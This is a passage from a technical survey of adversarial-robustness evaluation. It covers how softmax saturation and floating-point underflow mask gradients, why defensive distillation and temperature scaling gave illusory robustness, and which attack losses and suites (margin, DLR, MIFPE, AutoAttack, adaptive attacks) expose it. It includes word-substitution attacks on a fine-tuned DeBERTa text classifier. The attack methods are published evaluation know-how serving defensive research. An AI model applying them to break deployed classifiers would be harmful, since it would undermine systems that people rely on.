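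The smallest normal number, meaning one stored at full precision, is about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸. Subnormal numbers extend the range down to about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ by giving up precision. Anything below half of that underflows, meaning it rounds to zero.

With two classes and a large logit margin $m$, softmax gives the wrong class a probability $q$ of about $e^{-m}$, and the exact logit gradient is $(-q, q)$. The computed gradient departs from it as the margin grows:

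| Logit margin | What happens in 32-bit arithmetic | Computed logit gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 17 | Both entries survive | $(-q, q)$ |
| About 17 to 87 | The correct class's probability rounds to 1 | $(0, q)$ |
| About 87 to 104 | $q$ becomes subnormal, and some systems replace it with zero | $(0, q)$ or $(0, 0)$ |
| Above about 104 | $q$ rounds to zero | $(0, 0)$ |

The correct class's entry becomes zero early because it is the difference between $p_y$ and 1, which are nearly equal. The wrong class's entry is $q$ itself, so it stays nonzero until the margin is far larger.

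For margins between about 17 and 87, the computed gradient is nonzero but points in the wrong direction. The exact input gradient gives equal weight to lowering the correct logit and raising the wrong one. Once $p_y$ has rounded to 1, only the term that raises the wrong logit remains, and taking the sign of the gradient does not restore the missing term. Yu and colleagues analysed such errors separately for targeted and untargeted attacks, before and after the attack succeeds, and added a scaling factor to the attack's loss to reduce them.

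### Ballot classifiers without a defence

Ordinary training can produce margins this large. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to decide from greyscale images of 40 by 50 pixels whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. The classifiers had no defence against attack, but PGD often failed on its first step.

Mahmood and colleagues traced the failure by hand for two similar-looking pictures, both of which ResNet-20, a small convolutional network, classified correctly as marks. The first had logits of 49.218 for mark and −48.582 for non-mark, a margin of 97.8. The calculation then runs as follows:

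1. Exponentiating the logits gives about 2.4 × 10²¹ and 8.0 × 10⁻²².
2. The second number is far too small to change any digit of the first, so their sum equals the first number.
3. Dividing by the sum gives exactly 1 for mark and about 3.4 × 10⁻⁴³ for non-mark, which the computer replaced with 0.
4. Subtracting the label (1, 0) from the output (1, 0) leaves a logit gradient of (0, 0), so the input gradient is zero too.

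The second picture had logits of 18.516 and −18.059, a margin of 36.6. Its non-mark probability was 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is well within floating-point range. The mark's entry should round to zero here as well, but the non-mark's entry stays nonzero, so an attack still has a gradient to use.

Mahmood and colleagues attribute the zero in step 3 to underflow, but this explanation is not quite complete. The value 3.4 × 10⁻⁴³ is below the smallest normal number but about 240 times the smallest subnormal one, so strict 32-bit arithmetic would keep it, with two or three digits of precision. Some processors and software replace subnormal numbers with zero for speed, in which case the value becomes zero immediately. Otherwise, it can become zero during backpropagation, which multiplies it by the weights of the last layer. Its product with any weight smaller than about 0.002 in magnitude would round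 to zero. Mahmood and colleagues don't establish which of these happened.

They also suspect TensorFloat-32, a lower-precision format that PyTorch uses for convolutions on recent Nvidia chips. It has only 10 mantissa bits but the same 8-bit exponent as standard 32-bit floats, so it makes the logits less accurate without narrowing the range of values it can represent. They did not test 64-bit floats, which would keep $q$ above zero up to margins of about 700.

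Mahmood and colleagues trained one version of each network on plain filled and empty bubbles, and another on a larger set with more than 400,000 artificial borderline marks. To count the failures, they ran 20 steps of PGD on 500 marks and 500 non-marks that each network had classified correctly. The table gives the number of plain bubbles whose input gradient was exactly zero at the first step.

| Classifier | Training pictures | Marks, of 500 | Non-marks, of 500 |
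|---|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | Plain | 0 | 0 |
| Three-layer convolutional network | Plain | 500 | 0 |
| ResNet-20 | Plain | 500 | 500 |
| Linear support vector machine | Plain and borderline | 0 | 0 |
| Three-layer convolutional network | Plain and borderline | 498 | 0 |
| ResNet-20 | Plain and borderline | 23 | 156 |

The three-layer network trained on plain bubbles was also extremely confident about non-marks, with an average wrong-class probability of about 10⁻²¹. That is still far above the underflow limit, so it had no zero gradients for non-marks. For ResNet-20, the borderline pictures sharply reduced the number of zero gradients, probably because the network could no longer separate the two classes as widely.

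Mahmood and colleagues then raised the perturbation budget to 255/255, which lets an attacker turn any picture into any other. The true robust accuracy of any classifier that recognises both classes is therefore zero. They attacked with APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. When APGD used cross-entropy as its loss, ResNet-20 still had 100% accuracy after training on plain bubbles and 64.4% after training on the larger set. The three-layer network had 50% in both cases, and VGG-16, a deeper convolutional network, had 45.3% after training on the larger set. All of these figures fell to zero when APGD maximised a difference of logits instead.

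Measured accuracy sometimes rose with the budget, which true robust accuracy cannot do because a larger budget includes every change a smaller one allows. ResNet-20 trained on the larger set scored 16.8% at a budget of 4/255 and 64.7% at 16/255, but it scored zero at both budgets against the logit-difference attack.

The plain-bubble version of ResNet-20, which had zero gradients on all 1,000 bubbles, by contrast resisted the logit-difference attack at small budgets. Its accuracy was 100% at 8/255 and 92.1% at 32/255. An input with a zero gradient can therefore be close to the decision boundary or far from it.

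The explanation does not account for FGSM with cross-entropy, which reduced this same network's accuracy to 0% at the full budget. A zero gradient on the first step should have left every picture unchanged. Mahmood and colleagues note the exception but do not explain it.

### Defensive distillation

Nine years earlier, saturation had undone one of the best-known early defences. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed defensive distillation in 2015. It adapts a method for transferring what a large network has learned to a smaller one, but here both networks have the same size:

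1. Train a first network with softmax at a high temperature $T$, such as 100.
2. Run it on the training pictures at the same temperature and record its output probabilities as soft labels.
3. Train a second network on these soft labels, again at temperature $T$.
4. Use the second network with the temperature set back to 1.

Soft labels were meant to keep the second network from overfitting and so remove the blind spots where adversarial examples were thought to lie. Papernot and colleagues reported that the success rate of an attack on MNIST fell from 91% at a temperature of 1 to 24% at 5 and 0.5% at 100. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also mitigated FGSM.

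The last step makes the logits larger. During training, the logits are divided by 100 before the softmax, so the network has to make them about 100 times larger to produce confident outputs. At test time they are no longer divided. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that the sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 5.8 in an undistilled network and 482 in a distilled one. With logits this large, the wrong classes' probabilities and the gradient rounded to zero in 32-bit arithmetic in most cases.

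An attacker who knows this can divide the logits by $T$ again. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, did this and made two other minor changes to a standard attack. The modified attack reached its target class on 96.4% of MNIST images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. In their longer study, Carlini and Wagner built three new attacks, one for each of three norms, that use logits instead of probabilities. All three succeeded on every MNIST and CIFAR-10 image they tried.

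An attack with no fixed budget can succeed 100% of the time even if the boundary is further away, so the distances matter as well. For randomly chosen target classes, the average L2 distance to the adversarial examples rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner call the benefit marginal. That seems a little harsh for CIFAR-10, where the distance nearly doubled, but the distance was still small, and the benefit was far less than the earlier attack had suggested when its success rate fell from 91% to 0.5%. They also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found no relation between temperature and distance, with a correlation of −0.05. The earlier attack nevertheless failed more often as the temperature rose.

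One version of that older attack failed on distilled networks for a reason other than rounding. It read the logits directly, which avoided the vanishing gradient. However, it selects pixels that raise the target class's logit without raising the others, and it weights all logits equally, even those of classes that have no chance of being predicted. Inflating the logits magnifies irrelevant changes in those classes' logits, so the attack rejects pixels that would have worked.

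FGSM also continued to fail after the division by $T$, which Carlini and Wagner could not explain. It was already a weak targeted attack, reaching a random target class for only 42% of images on their undistilled MNIST network. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) later reported that much simpler attacks than Carlini and Wagner's, including a targeted gradient-sign method, can get past defensive distillation. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* reports that Papernot and colleagues published an extended version of the defence that addressed the numerical instabilities.

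### Changing only the test-time temperature

Defensive distillation retrains the network, so in principle it could move the decision boundary. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) avoided this in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* by changing only the temperature of already trained text classifiers, which left every text's predicted class unchanged.

Their main example is DeBERTa, a pretrained language model that they fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They tested it with four attacks that make small edits to a text. TextFooler, PWWS and BAE replace words, and DeepWordBug changes characters. The attacks look for influential words by checking how the output probability responds to an edit, and then change those words. They do not follow an input gradient, because text has no continuous values, like those of pixels, to adjust slightly.

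On clean reviews the classifier scored 89.0% at every temperature. The table gives its accuracy under attack, in percent.

| Version of the classifier | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal temperature | 31.4 | 17.8 | 20.4 | 20.1 |
| Very low temperature | 37.7 | 54.4 | 59.3 | 65.6 |
| Very low, attacked after recalibration | 31.4 | 17.8 | 20.5 | 21.6 |
| Very high temperature | 31.2 | 21.0 | 25.2 | 32.2 |
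| Very high, attacked after recalibration | 31.5 | 21.9 | 27.6 | 31.5 |
| Very high, attacked after direct search | 31.4 | 17.8 | 20.9 | 22.0 |

The low temperature tripled accuracy under TextFooler but did not make any review harder to misclassify. The absolute gain was larger on AGNews, a collection of news articles in four classes, where accuracy under TextFooler rose from 31.6% to 84.8%.

A very low temperature brings the classifier's confidence close to 100% on almost every text. Deleting an important word then has nearly the same effect on the output as deleting an unimportant one, so the attack cannot identify which word to change. Raina and colleagues compared each attack's word rankings for the same reviews at the normal and low temperatures. The rank correlation averaged only 0.28 for PWWS and 0.29 for TextFooler. With two classes and exact arithmetic, changing the temperature cannot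 reverse which of two texts has the higher probability for a given class. The changes in ranking therefore probably come mostly from rounding, which turns many different probabilities into 1.0.

A very high temperature also hinders the search, because it pushes the classifier's confidence too close to 50%. Average confidence on clean reviews was 50.00007%. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers just above 0.5 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so only about a dozen steps separated a typical prediction from an even split. Changes in the logits that are too small to move the confidence by a full step are lost to rounding.

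High temperatures cause a related problem for gradient attacks on images. The factor of $1/T$ in the logit gradient does not affect attacks that use only the gradient's sign, but a flat output also spreads the weight almost evenly over the wrong classes. For the cat picture, with logits of 4 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for truck, a temperature of 10 gives dog and truck weights of 0.031 and 0.028. The attack then pushes towards both about equally, although dog has the larger logit.

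The remedy is to attack a version of the classifier with sensible confidence and use the results on the original:

1. Collect a set of texts with known labels.
2. Find the temperature that gives the lowest cross-entropy on these texts.
3. Divide the logits by this temperature and run the attack on the rescaled classifier.
4. Test the texts that the attack produces on the original classifier.

The rescaled and original classifiers always predict the same class, so any input that fools the rescaled one also fools the original. For the overconfident classifier, attacking the rescaled version lowered accuracy under TextFooler from 54.4% to 17.8%, the same as the normal figure.

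Recalibration had almost no effect on the underconfident classifier. Raina and colleagues find the temperature by gradient descent and suggest that this works poorly here because the right temperature lies in the narrow range between 0 and 1. They therefore also tried different temperatures directly and kept the one at which DeepWordBug was most effective on validation texts. This lowered accuracy under TextFooler from 21.0% to 17.8%. The direct search is much slower, and against a commercial service it would require many similar queries, which would be conspicuous.

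Developers can also create an overconfident classifier by accident. Raina and colleagues found that gradient normalisation, which rescales each weight update to a fixed length, raised average confidence on clean reviews from 97.1% to 99.96%. Accuracy under the TextFooler attack rose to 47.2%, but fell to 18.8% after recalibration. An adversarial training method that includes gradient normalisation, and that had shown promise on images, reached 56.5% before recalibration and 18.4% afterwards. Most of its apparent advantage over ordinary training therefore came from high confidence.

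Recalibration does not make every attack stronger. It barely changed the results for networks that Raina and colleagues trained adversarially without gradient normalisation. For a version that uses PGD on word representations, accuracy under TextFooler went from 19.92% to 19.90%. Testing with adversarial examples transferred from another model would have been a poor substitute for recalibration, since the overconfident adversarially trained classifier had 52.5% accuracy on texts that fooled the ordinary one.

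### Training at a high temperature

Temperature during training can change the weights and therefore the decision boundary, so it could produce a real gain in robustness. But training at a high temperature and testing at 1 repeats the procedure that inflated the logits in defensive distillation, without the soft labels. Any test therefore has to remove the effect of logit scale before it can show a real gain.

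Raina and colleagues did this by training the film-review classifier at a temperature of 200 and recalibrating it before each attack. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Attack | Trained at 1, recalibrated | Trained at 200, not recalibrated | Trained at 200, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 32.4 | 38.9 | 35.8 |
| TextFooler | 18.8 | 56.6 | 26.8 |
| PWWS | 21.4 | 61.0 | 31.5 |
| DeepWordBug | 21.1 | 67.2 | 35.2 |

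Under TextFooler, an apparent gain of 38 points shrinks to 8. This smaller gain came with a loss of about one point of accuracy on clean reviews, and its standard deviation across training runs was 4.6 points. Of the six temperatures Raina and colleagues tried, 200 gave the best results under these same attacks, so the figures are probably somewhat inflated.

Results on other datasets were uneven. On a test of grammatical acceptability, a training temperature of 10 raised accuracy under TextFooler from 5.4% to 9.2%. On a paraphrase task, the same temperature helped by about five points, but a temperature of 50 made the classifier seven points worse than one trained the ordinary way. On classifying emotions in tweets, raising the temperature brought no clear gain until it reached 200, by which point accuracy on clean tweets had dropped from 92.7% to 85.7%.

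On AGNews, a higher training temperature lowered robustness. Accuracy under TextFooler fell from 29.5% to 23.5% at a temperature of 20, and it also fell under the other three attacks. With about a tenth of the training data, a higher temperature instead raised accuracy under TextFooler from 32.3% to 38.3%. Raina and colleagues do not explain the difference.

One suggestion is that a high temperature forces the network to push the logits of different classes further apart, so an attack has to change the logits more. This is not convincing on its own, because larger logits can also change more with each edit to the text. The robustness gains that remain after recalibration need some other cause, such as a change in which texts lie close to the decision boundary.

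All four attacks use output probabilities, so they are sensitive to logit scale. Recalibration removes the common scale factor before the attacks begin, but it fits a single temperature to clean texts, and Raina and colleagues did not report the stronger direct search for these classifiers. The gains that remain after recalibration are therefore best treated as upper bounds, though they are far better supported than the gains measured without it.

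Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax*, reported a much more dramatic effect on images. They trained networks at temperatures from 0.1 to 100 and attacked them with 20 steps of PGD and with an attack of Carlini and Wagner's, both under an L-infinity budget of 8/255. These are their results, in percent, for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10:

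| Training temperature | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under Carlini and Wagner's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3 | 0 | 19.2 |
| 10 | 95.4 | 0.6 | 39.8 |
| 30 | 95.3 | 91.1 | 43.4 |
| 50 | 94.9 | 93.0 | 36.1 |
| 100 | 95.1 | 94.3 | 37.3 |

At a temperature of 100, PGD lowered the network's accuracy by less than one point, although the network had not been trained on attacks. For comparison, Mahmood and colleagues cite a robust accuracy of 70.7% for a leading CIFAR-10 defence based on adversarial training. A vision transformer's accuracy under PGD likewise rose from 0% at a training temperature of 1 to 97.8% at 50.

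Attacking a network at a temperature of 1 attenuates its gradients if it was trained at 50, because its logits have grown to suit division by 50 and softmax saturates without that division. Xuan and colleagues, who ran both attacks at a temperature of 1, argue that this setting avoids attenuation. Underflow would produce a jump like the one they report, from 0.6% to 91.1% between training temperatures of 10 and 30. If a typical picture had a margin of 5 after division by the training temperature, its margin before division would be 50 in the first network and 150 in the second, on either side of the underflow limit. This is an inference, because Xuan and colleagues did not count zero gradients. They did observe that PGD hardly changed the logits of networks trained at high temperatures, which is also what would happen if the attack had stalled.

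Their own explanation is that a high training temperature places all the wrong classes at similar distances from a picture's features. An untargeted attack then has no obvious class to aim for, and its gradient is weak. They also argue that the gradient of a confident network hardly involves the correct class. This is true only when $p_y$ has rounded to 1. In exact arithmetic, the correct class's entry in the logit gradient is always equal in size and opposite in sign to the sum of the other entries.

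Even if the wrong classes lie at similar distances, an attacker can choose one and aim for it. Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that their networks do not withstand targeted attacks, and they count the logit-based attacks in AutoAttack as targeted because these single out the strongest wrong class. But an attacker who wants any error at all can still use a targeted attack. If the attack succeeds on an input within the perturbation limit, that input must not count towards the defence's robust accuracy.

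The last column of the table is harder to interpret. Carlini and Wagner built their attack on logit differences, which do not saturate, and networks trained at high temperatures kept less than half as much accuracy under it as under PGD. However, Xuan and colleagues describe both attacks as using cross-entropy at a temperature of 1, so it is unclear which loss they maximised. Their run of Carlini and Wagner's attack was also weak, leaving 19.2% accuracy on the ordinary network, which PGD reduced to zero. The rise from 19.2% to between 36% and 43% may include some real robustness, but these figures are not enough to show how much. Xuan and colleagues did not recalibrate the networks or report results under AutoAttack.

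The improvement on unattacked pictures is easier to accept because measuring it does not require gradients. Raising the training temperature from 1 to 30 increased ResNet-50's accuracy by one percentage point on clean CIFAR-10 pictures and from 72.5% to 74.9% on pictures with common corruptions. The training temperature evidently changed what the network learned as well as the size of its logits.

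Xuan and colleagues also combined temperature scaling with adversarial training, applying the temperature only to the loss on clean images. Accuracy under PGD was 42.6% at a temperature of 1, fell to 41.0% at 10 and rose to 49.2% at 70. The loss on attacked images still used a temperature of 1, so it penalised confident errors heavily and encouraged small logits. That makes saturation a less likely explanation for the gain, but they call the experiment preliminary and tested it only with PGD on cross-entropy.

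## Choosing the loss that an attack maximises

Many of the attacks in the previous section relied on misleading cross-entropy gradients, but a white-box attacker can maximise any other function of the logits instead. This function, the attack loss, needs a gradient that doesn't vanish, and it should rise only as the network gets closer to a wrong answer. Cross-entropy can violate both requirements.

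### A higher loss without an error

Even a perfect optimiser can miss an adversarial example if it maximises cross-entropy. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, argues that raising this loss gives no guarantee that the classification error will rise. A network with ten classes shows why. Suppose that an attacker can reach two points within the perturbation budget:

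- At the first, the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.11 and each of the other nine about 0.099. The prediction is correct, and the loss is −log 0.11, or about 2.21.
- At the second, the network gives the correct class 0.49 and one wrong class 0.51. The prediction is wrong, but the loss is only about 0.71.

An attacker who maximises cross-entropy prefers the first point and reports that the attack failed.

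With $K$ classes, a cross-entropy loss below log 2 means the correct class has more than half the probability, so the prediction is right. A loss above log $K$ means the correct class has a probability below $1/K$, so some other class must have a higher one. Between these two values, the loss doesn't determine whether the prediction is right. This range runs from 0.69 to 2.30 for ten classes and from 0.69 to 6.91 for a thousand. With two classes the range disappears, and cross-entropy rises exactly when the logit margin falls.

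Robey concludes that the defender and the attacker should optimise different objectives. The defender can minimise a smooth upper bound on the classification error, but the attacker needs a continuous objective equivalent to the error.

The mismatch also affects comparisons between networks. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) prove in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* that a loss, averaged over the worst allowed perturbations, always ranks classifiers in the same order as their robust error only if it takes one value on all correct answers for a given class and a fixed amount more on all errors. Such a loss has zero gradient almost everywhere, so its gradient cannot guide an attack. For losses with useful gradients, including cross-entropy and the logit margin, they prove that a classifier with almost no robust accuracy can have a lower worst-case loss than a perfectly robust one. The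 proof allows arbitrary classifiers, but Le and colleagues also found pairs of trained CIFAR-10 networks that cross-entropy and classification error ranked in opposite orders. An attack can use a loss to guide its search, but the result to report is the number of misclassified inputs.

### The logit margin and the difference-of-logits ratio

Carlini and Wagner's remedy was to maximise the negative of the logit margin:

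$$L_{\text{CW}} = \max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y .$$

This loss is positive when the network misclassifies the picture and negative when it doesn't, so an attacker who finds its maximum within the budget also finds an adversarial example if one exists. Its logit gradient, unlike that of the hinge loss, stays at −1 for the correct class and +1 for the strongest wrong class however confident the network is.

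One weakness is that the loss depends on logit scale. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, note that an extreme rescaling could in principle still mask its gradient. They propose the difference-of-logits ratio, or DLR, which divides the margin by another difference of logits:

$$L_{\text{DLR}} = \frac{\max_{j \neq y} z_j - z_y}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}} .$$

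Here $\pi_1$ is the class with the largest logit and $\pi_3$ the class with the third largest. Adding the same number to all the logits, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves the ratio unchanged. For the cat picture with logits of 4 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for truck, DLR is −3/4 both before and after the tenfold increase. DLR lies between −1 and 0 for every correctly classified picture.

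DLR's denominator favours points where the top two logits are close together and the third is well below them, which pushes the attack towards one particular wrong class. The loss needs at least three classes. Until the attack succeeds, it ignores every logit outside the top three and stays at −1 whenever the two strongest wrong classes are tied, whatever the margin. DLR can therefore guide an attack poorly when a network gives all wrong classes nearly equal logits.

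### Choosing a target

The wrong class with the largest logit isn't always the easiest to reach, so an untargeted margin attack may start by pushing the input towards that class and never find a nearer boundary with another. Targeting each wrong class in turn avoids this.

Croce and Hein's targeted DLR for a target class $t$ is

$$L_{\text{DLR},t} = \frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{\pi_1} - \tfrac{1}{2}(z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4})} .$$

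The denominator now uses the average of the third- and fourth-largest logits. With the third-largest alone, the loss would be constant at −1 whenever the target was the third-ranked class. This version needs at least four classes.

Croce and Hein compared five restarts of the untargeted attack with one run against each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted attack gave lower robust accuracy for 35 of 36 networks. For one CIFAR-10 network, robust accuracy fell from 48.4% to 35.9%. On MNIST, the untargeted attack was usually slightly stronger. Nine targets cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but fewer than 1% of them on ImageNet, so the method relies on the easiest target being among the nine highest-scoring classes.

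### MIFPE and its scaling factor

Another approach keeps cross-entropy but rescales the logits before softmax. MIFPE, short for "minimise the impact of floating-point errors", divides them by the gap between the two largest:

$$L_{\text{MIFPE}} = L_{\text{CE}}\!\left(\frac{z}{\Delta},\, y\right), \qquad \Delta = z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_2} .$$

MIFPE divides the logits by $\Delta$, the gap between the top two, so those two always differ by 1 and the output can't saturate. The attacker recomputes $\Delta$ at every step but treats it as a constant when taking the gradient. Unlike the margin and DLR losses, MIFPE uses all the logits. It is undefined when the top two logits are equal.

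The table gives the logit gradients of these losses for the cat picture.

| Attack loss | Logits 4, 1, 0 | Logits 40, 10, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | −1, 1, 0 | −1, 1, 0 |
| DLR | −0.063, 0.250, −0.188 | −0.0063, 0.0250, −0.0188 |
| MIFPE | −0.129, 0.075, 0.054 | −0.0129, 0.0075, 0.0054 |

The second network's Jacobian is ten times larger, but the logit gradients of DLR and MIFPE are ten times smaller, so each loss produces the same input gradient for both networks. The margin's input gradient grows tenfold but keeps its direction. Much of the DLR gradient in this example goes toward lowering the truck logit, which does not help raise the dog logit above the cat logit.

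Dividing by exactly $\Delta$ was an empirical choice. Yu and colleagues derived a better factor by asking how to keep the rounding error small relative to the useful part of the gradient. Suppose the attack multiplies the logits by $c$, and let $p_1$ be the resulting probability of the top class. While the picture is still correctly classified, the part of the input gradient that closes the margin is

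$$c\,(1 - p_1)\, \nabla_x (z_{\pi_2} - z_{\pi_1}) .$$

They assume that the rounding error has a fixed upper limit, $2^{-23}$ for 32-bit numbers, so its relative size is smallest when this term is largest. The gradient of the logit difference doesn't depend on $c$, which leaves $c(1 - p_1)$ to maximise. If $c$ is too small, the first factor is tiny. If it is too large, softmax saturates and the second factor vanishes. Writing $c = t/\Delta$ and setting the derivative to zero gives

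$$t^* = \frac{\Delta\, B (B - 1)}{-S}, \qquad B = \sum_j e^{c(z_j - z_{\pi_1})}, \qquad S = \sum_j (z_j - z_{\pi_1})\, e^{c(z_j - z_{\pi_1})} .$$

Part of the derivation treats $B$ and $S$ as constants, but both depend on $t$, so the formula is an equation that still has to be solved for $t^*$. The fixed error limit is also a simplification, because floating-point numbers are more closely spaced when they are smaller.

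Solving the equation for two classes gives a $t^*$ of about 1.28, though the original choice of $t = 1$ already achieves 97% of the maximum. With ten classes and all nine wrong logits tied, $t^*$ is about 2.1. The improved loss, T-MIFPE, recomputes $t^*$ at each step and uses separate formulas for targeted attacks and for images that the attack has already moved across the decision boundary.

### How the attack losses compare

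Yu and colleagues tested 30 networks with the same 100-step PGD attack, changing only the loss. The table shows robust accuracy, in percent, for six of them. Neural level sets is a defence from 2019, and the other five are variants of adversarial training. The AutoAttack column comes from an evaluation with at least 4,900 steps.

| Defence and dataset | Cross-entropy | Logit margin | DLR | MIFPE | T-MIFPE | AutoAttack |
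|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural level sets, CIFAR-10 | 79.12 | 40.07 | 45.10 | 40.15 | 40.12 | 39.77 |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 55.21 | 53.94 | 54.11 | 53.27 | 53.27 | 53.08 |
| MMA training, CIFAR-10 | 47.69 | 48.66 | 48.69 | 47.24 | 47.05 | 39.76 |
| Fast adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 45.75 | 45.81 | 46.89 | 43.57 | 43.57 | 43.21 |
| Adversarial weight perturbation, CIFAR-100 | 33.09 | 30.74 | 31.13 | 29.32 | 29.28 | 28.86 |
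| Fast adversarial training, MNIST | 86.82 | 86.96 | 87.42 | 86.60 | 86.59 | 82.93 |

The neural level sets network has a clean accuracy of 81.30%, so PGD barely reduced its accuracy when maximising cross-entropy, but halved it when maximising the logit margin. Croce and Hein had already found that nearly every entry of this network's cross-entropy gradient was zero, and that dividing the logits by a constant made PGD far more effective.

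On the other CIFAR-10 networks, cross-entropy was usually one to three points weaker than MIFPE. A likelier explanation than rounding is that MIFPE concentrates on the second-ranked class as the margin shrinks. If the top logit leads the second by 0.1 and the third by 1, dividing by 0.1 turns these leads into 1 and 10, and the third class loses almost all its weight. That would reduce the mismatch Robey describes. Rounding probably isn't the main reason, since adversarial training tends to keep logits small, but Yu and colleagues didn't separate the two effects.

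The claim that MIFPE and T-MIFPE consistently beat cross-entropy holds with one exception, an MNIST network on which T-MIFPE left 93.07% accuracy and cross-entropy left 93.06%. T-MIFPE never improved on MIFPE by more than 0.2 percentage points.

The margin attack was at least slightly stronger than DLR on all 30 networks, whereas Croce and Hein preferred DLR. Their comparison covered 43 networks, including several broken defences, and the margin attack was up to 21 points worse than DLR and at most 5 points better. DLR's advantage is therefore that it avoids occasional large failures, which wouldn't show up in a set of mostly sound networks.

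For MMA training, even the most effective loss in the table left accuracy about seven points higher than AutoAttack did. Croce and Hein's results for a similar MMA network suggest that the attacks fell short because they did not target specific classes. That network kept 50.3% accuracy under untargeted DLR, but 41.7% under targeted DLR.

### AutoAttack's four components

AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings, so researchers don't have to tune it for each defence. Two of the attacks use APGD, which Croce and Hein designed because PGD's results depend heavily on its step size. APGD starts with a step size of twice the perturbation budget and checks its progress at set points. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the previous check raised the loss, or if the previous check left the step size unchanged and the best loss hasn't improved since. After each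 halving, it restarts from the best point found so far.

The four components cover different failures:

1. **APGD on cross-entropy** is untargeted and runs once for 100 steps. It is a stronger version of the standard attack, and it did best against defences that use randomness.
2. **APGD on targeted DLR** runs for 100 steps against each of nine targets. It copes with saturated outputs and with boundaries that an untargeted attack overlooks.
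3. **Targeted FAB**, the fast adaptive boundary attack, looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary instead of maximising a loss within the budget. It linearises the boundary between the correct class and each of nine targets, using gradients of the logits.
4. **Square Attack** uses no gradients. It tries random changes and reads the network's scores, with up to 5,000 queries per picture, so it can succeed where gradients are zero or misleading.

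An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran the attacks on 49 deterministic networks from published defences and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one. The reduction exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight.

The results also show why one attack isn't enough. APGD on cross-entropy left one CIFAR-10 network with 89.5% accuracy, but targeted DLR reduced its accuracy to zero. On a network with the discontinuous activation function k-winners-take-all, FAB found no adversarial examples, whereas Square Attack cut accuracy from 79.3% to 20.4%. Targeted DLR was the most dependable of the four, never more than 12 percentage points behind the best, while cross-entropy was as many as 89 points behind.

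Targeted attacks are slow because each target needs its own run. Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026), in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, nearly matched their strength with a single untargeted run that uses cross-entropy only for the initialisation gradient and DLR after that. The initialisation gradient matters a lot because APGD's first step is large enough to move almost every pixel value to the edge of an L-infinity budget. A refined version, A+, adds a few steps that push the image away from its tenth-ranked class, until the class in tenth place stops changing.

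| Untargeted or targeted attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 time | Tiny ImageNet accuracy | Tiny ImageNet time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 70.28% | 272 s | 37.43% | 648 s |
| DLR | 68.23% | 276 s | 32.52% | 647 s |
| Cross-entropy, then DLR | 67.67% | 276 s | 31.44% | 648 s |
| A+ | 67.44% | 275 s | 31.40% | 648 s |
| Targeted DLR | 67.29% | 1,938 s | 31.28% | 3,294 s |

Running DLR first and cross-entropy second was weaker than DLR alone. Across the twelve networks that Al-Najjar and Jelasity tested, A+ came within 0.7 points of the targeted attack. These were all conventional robust models, so the savings may not carry over to defences that change the output function. On a saturated network, the initial cross-entropy gradient could be zero.

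### Designing an attack for one defence

A fixed set of attacks can't account for every defence. AutoAttack left the k-winners-take-all network with 18.5% accuracy, but Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, reduced the accuracy of a similar network to 0.16%. They used an adaptive attack, which is designed with full knowledge of a particular defence and targets its weak point. They studied thirteen defences from leading conferences and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one, although nearly all the original papers had already tried adaptive attacks.

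They began each time by reading the paper and the code for reasons why the original attack might have failed. The attacks they then built were simpler than those in the original papers, and broadly followed these steps:

1. **Attack the whole defence as one function.** One defence compressed each picture with a Fourier-type transform before classifying it. The transform was already differentiable, so an existing attack worked once it included this step. It needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, about the same as for an undefended network.
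2. **Find the part that blocks the gradient.** If the attack stalls, the cause is often one component. Removing it is the simplest option when the predictions don't depend on it.
3. **Approximate what can't be removed.** For a layer with no useful derivative, the attacker runs the real layer forwards but substitutes a similar smooth function when computing gradients. If the layer only cleans up the picture, the substitute can be the identity function. For a random layer, the attacker averages gradients over many random draws.
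4. **Choose a loss that tracks success.** The loss should be easy to optimise, and higher values should always mean a stronger attack.
5. **Run the attack until it stops improving.** This may take more steps, several random starts, or a separate attempt for each target class.

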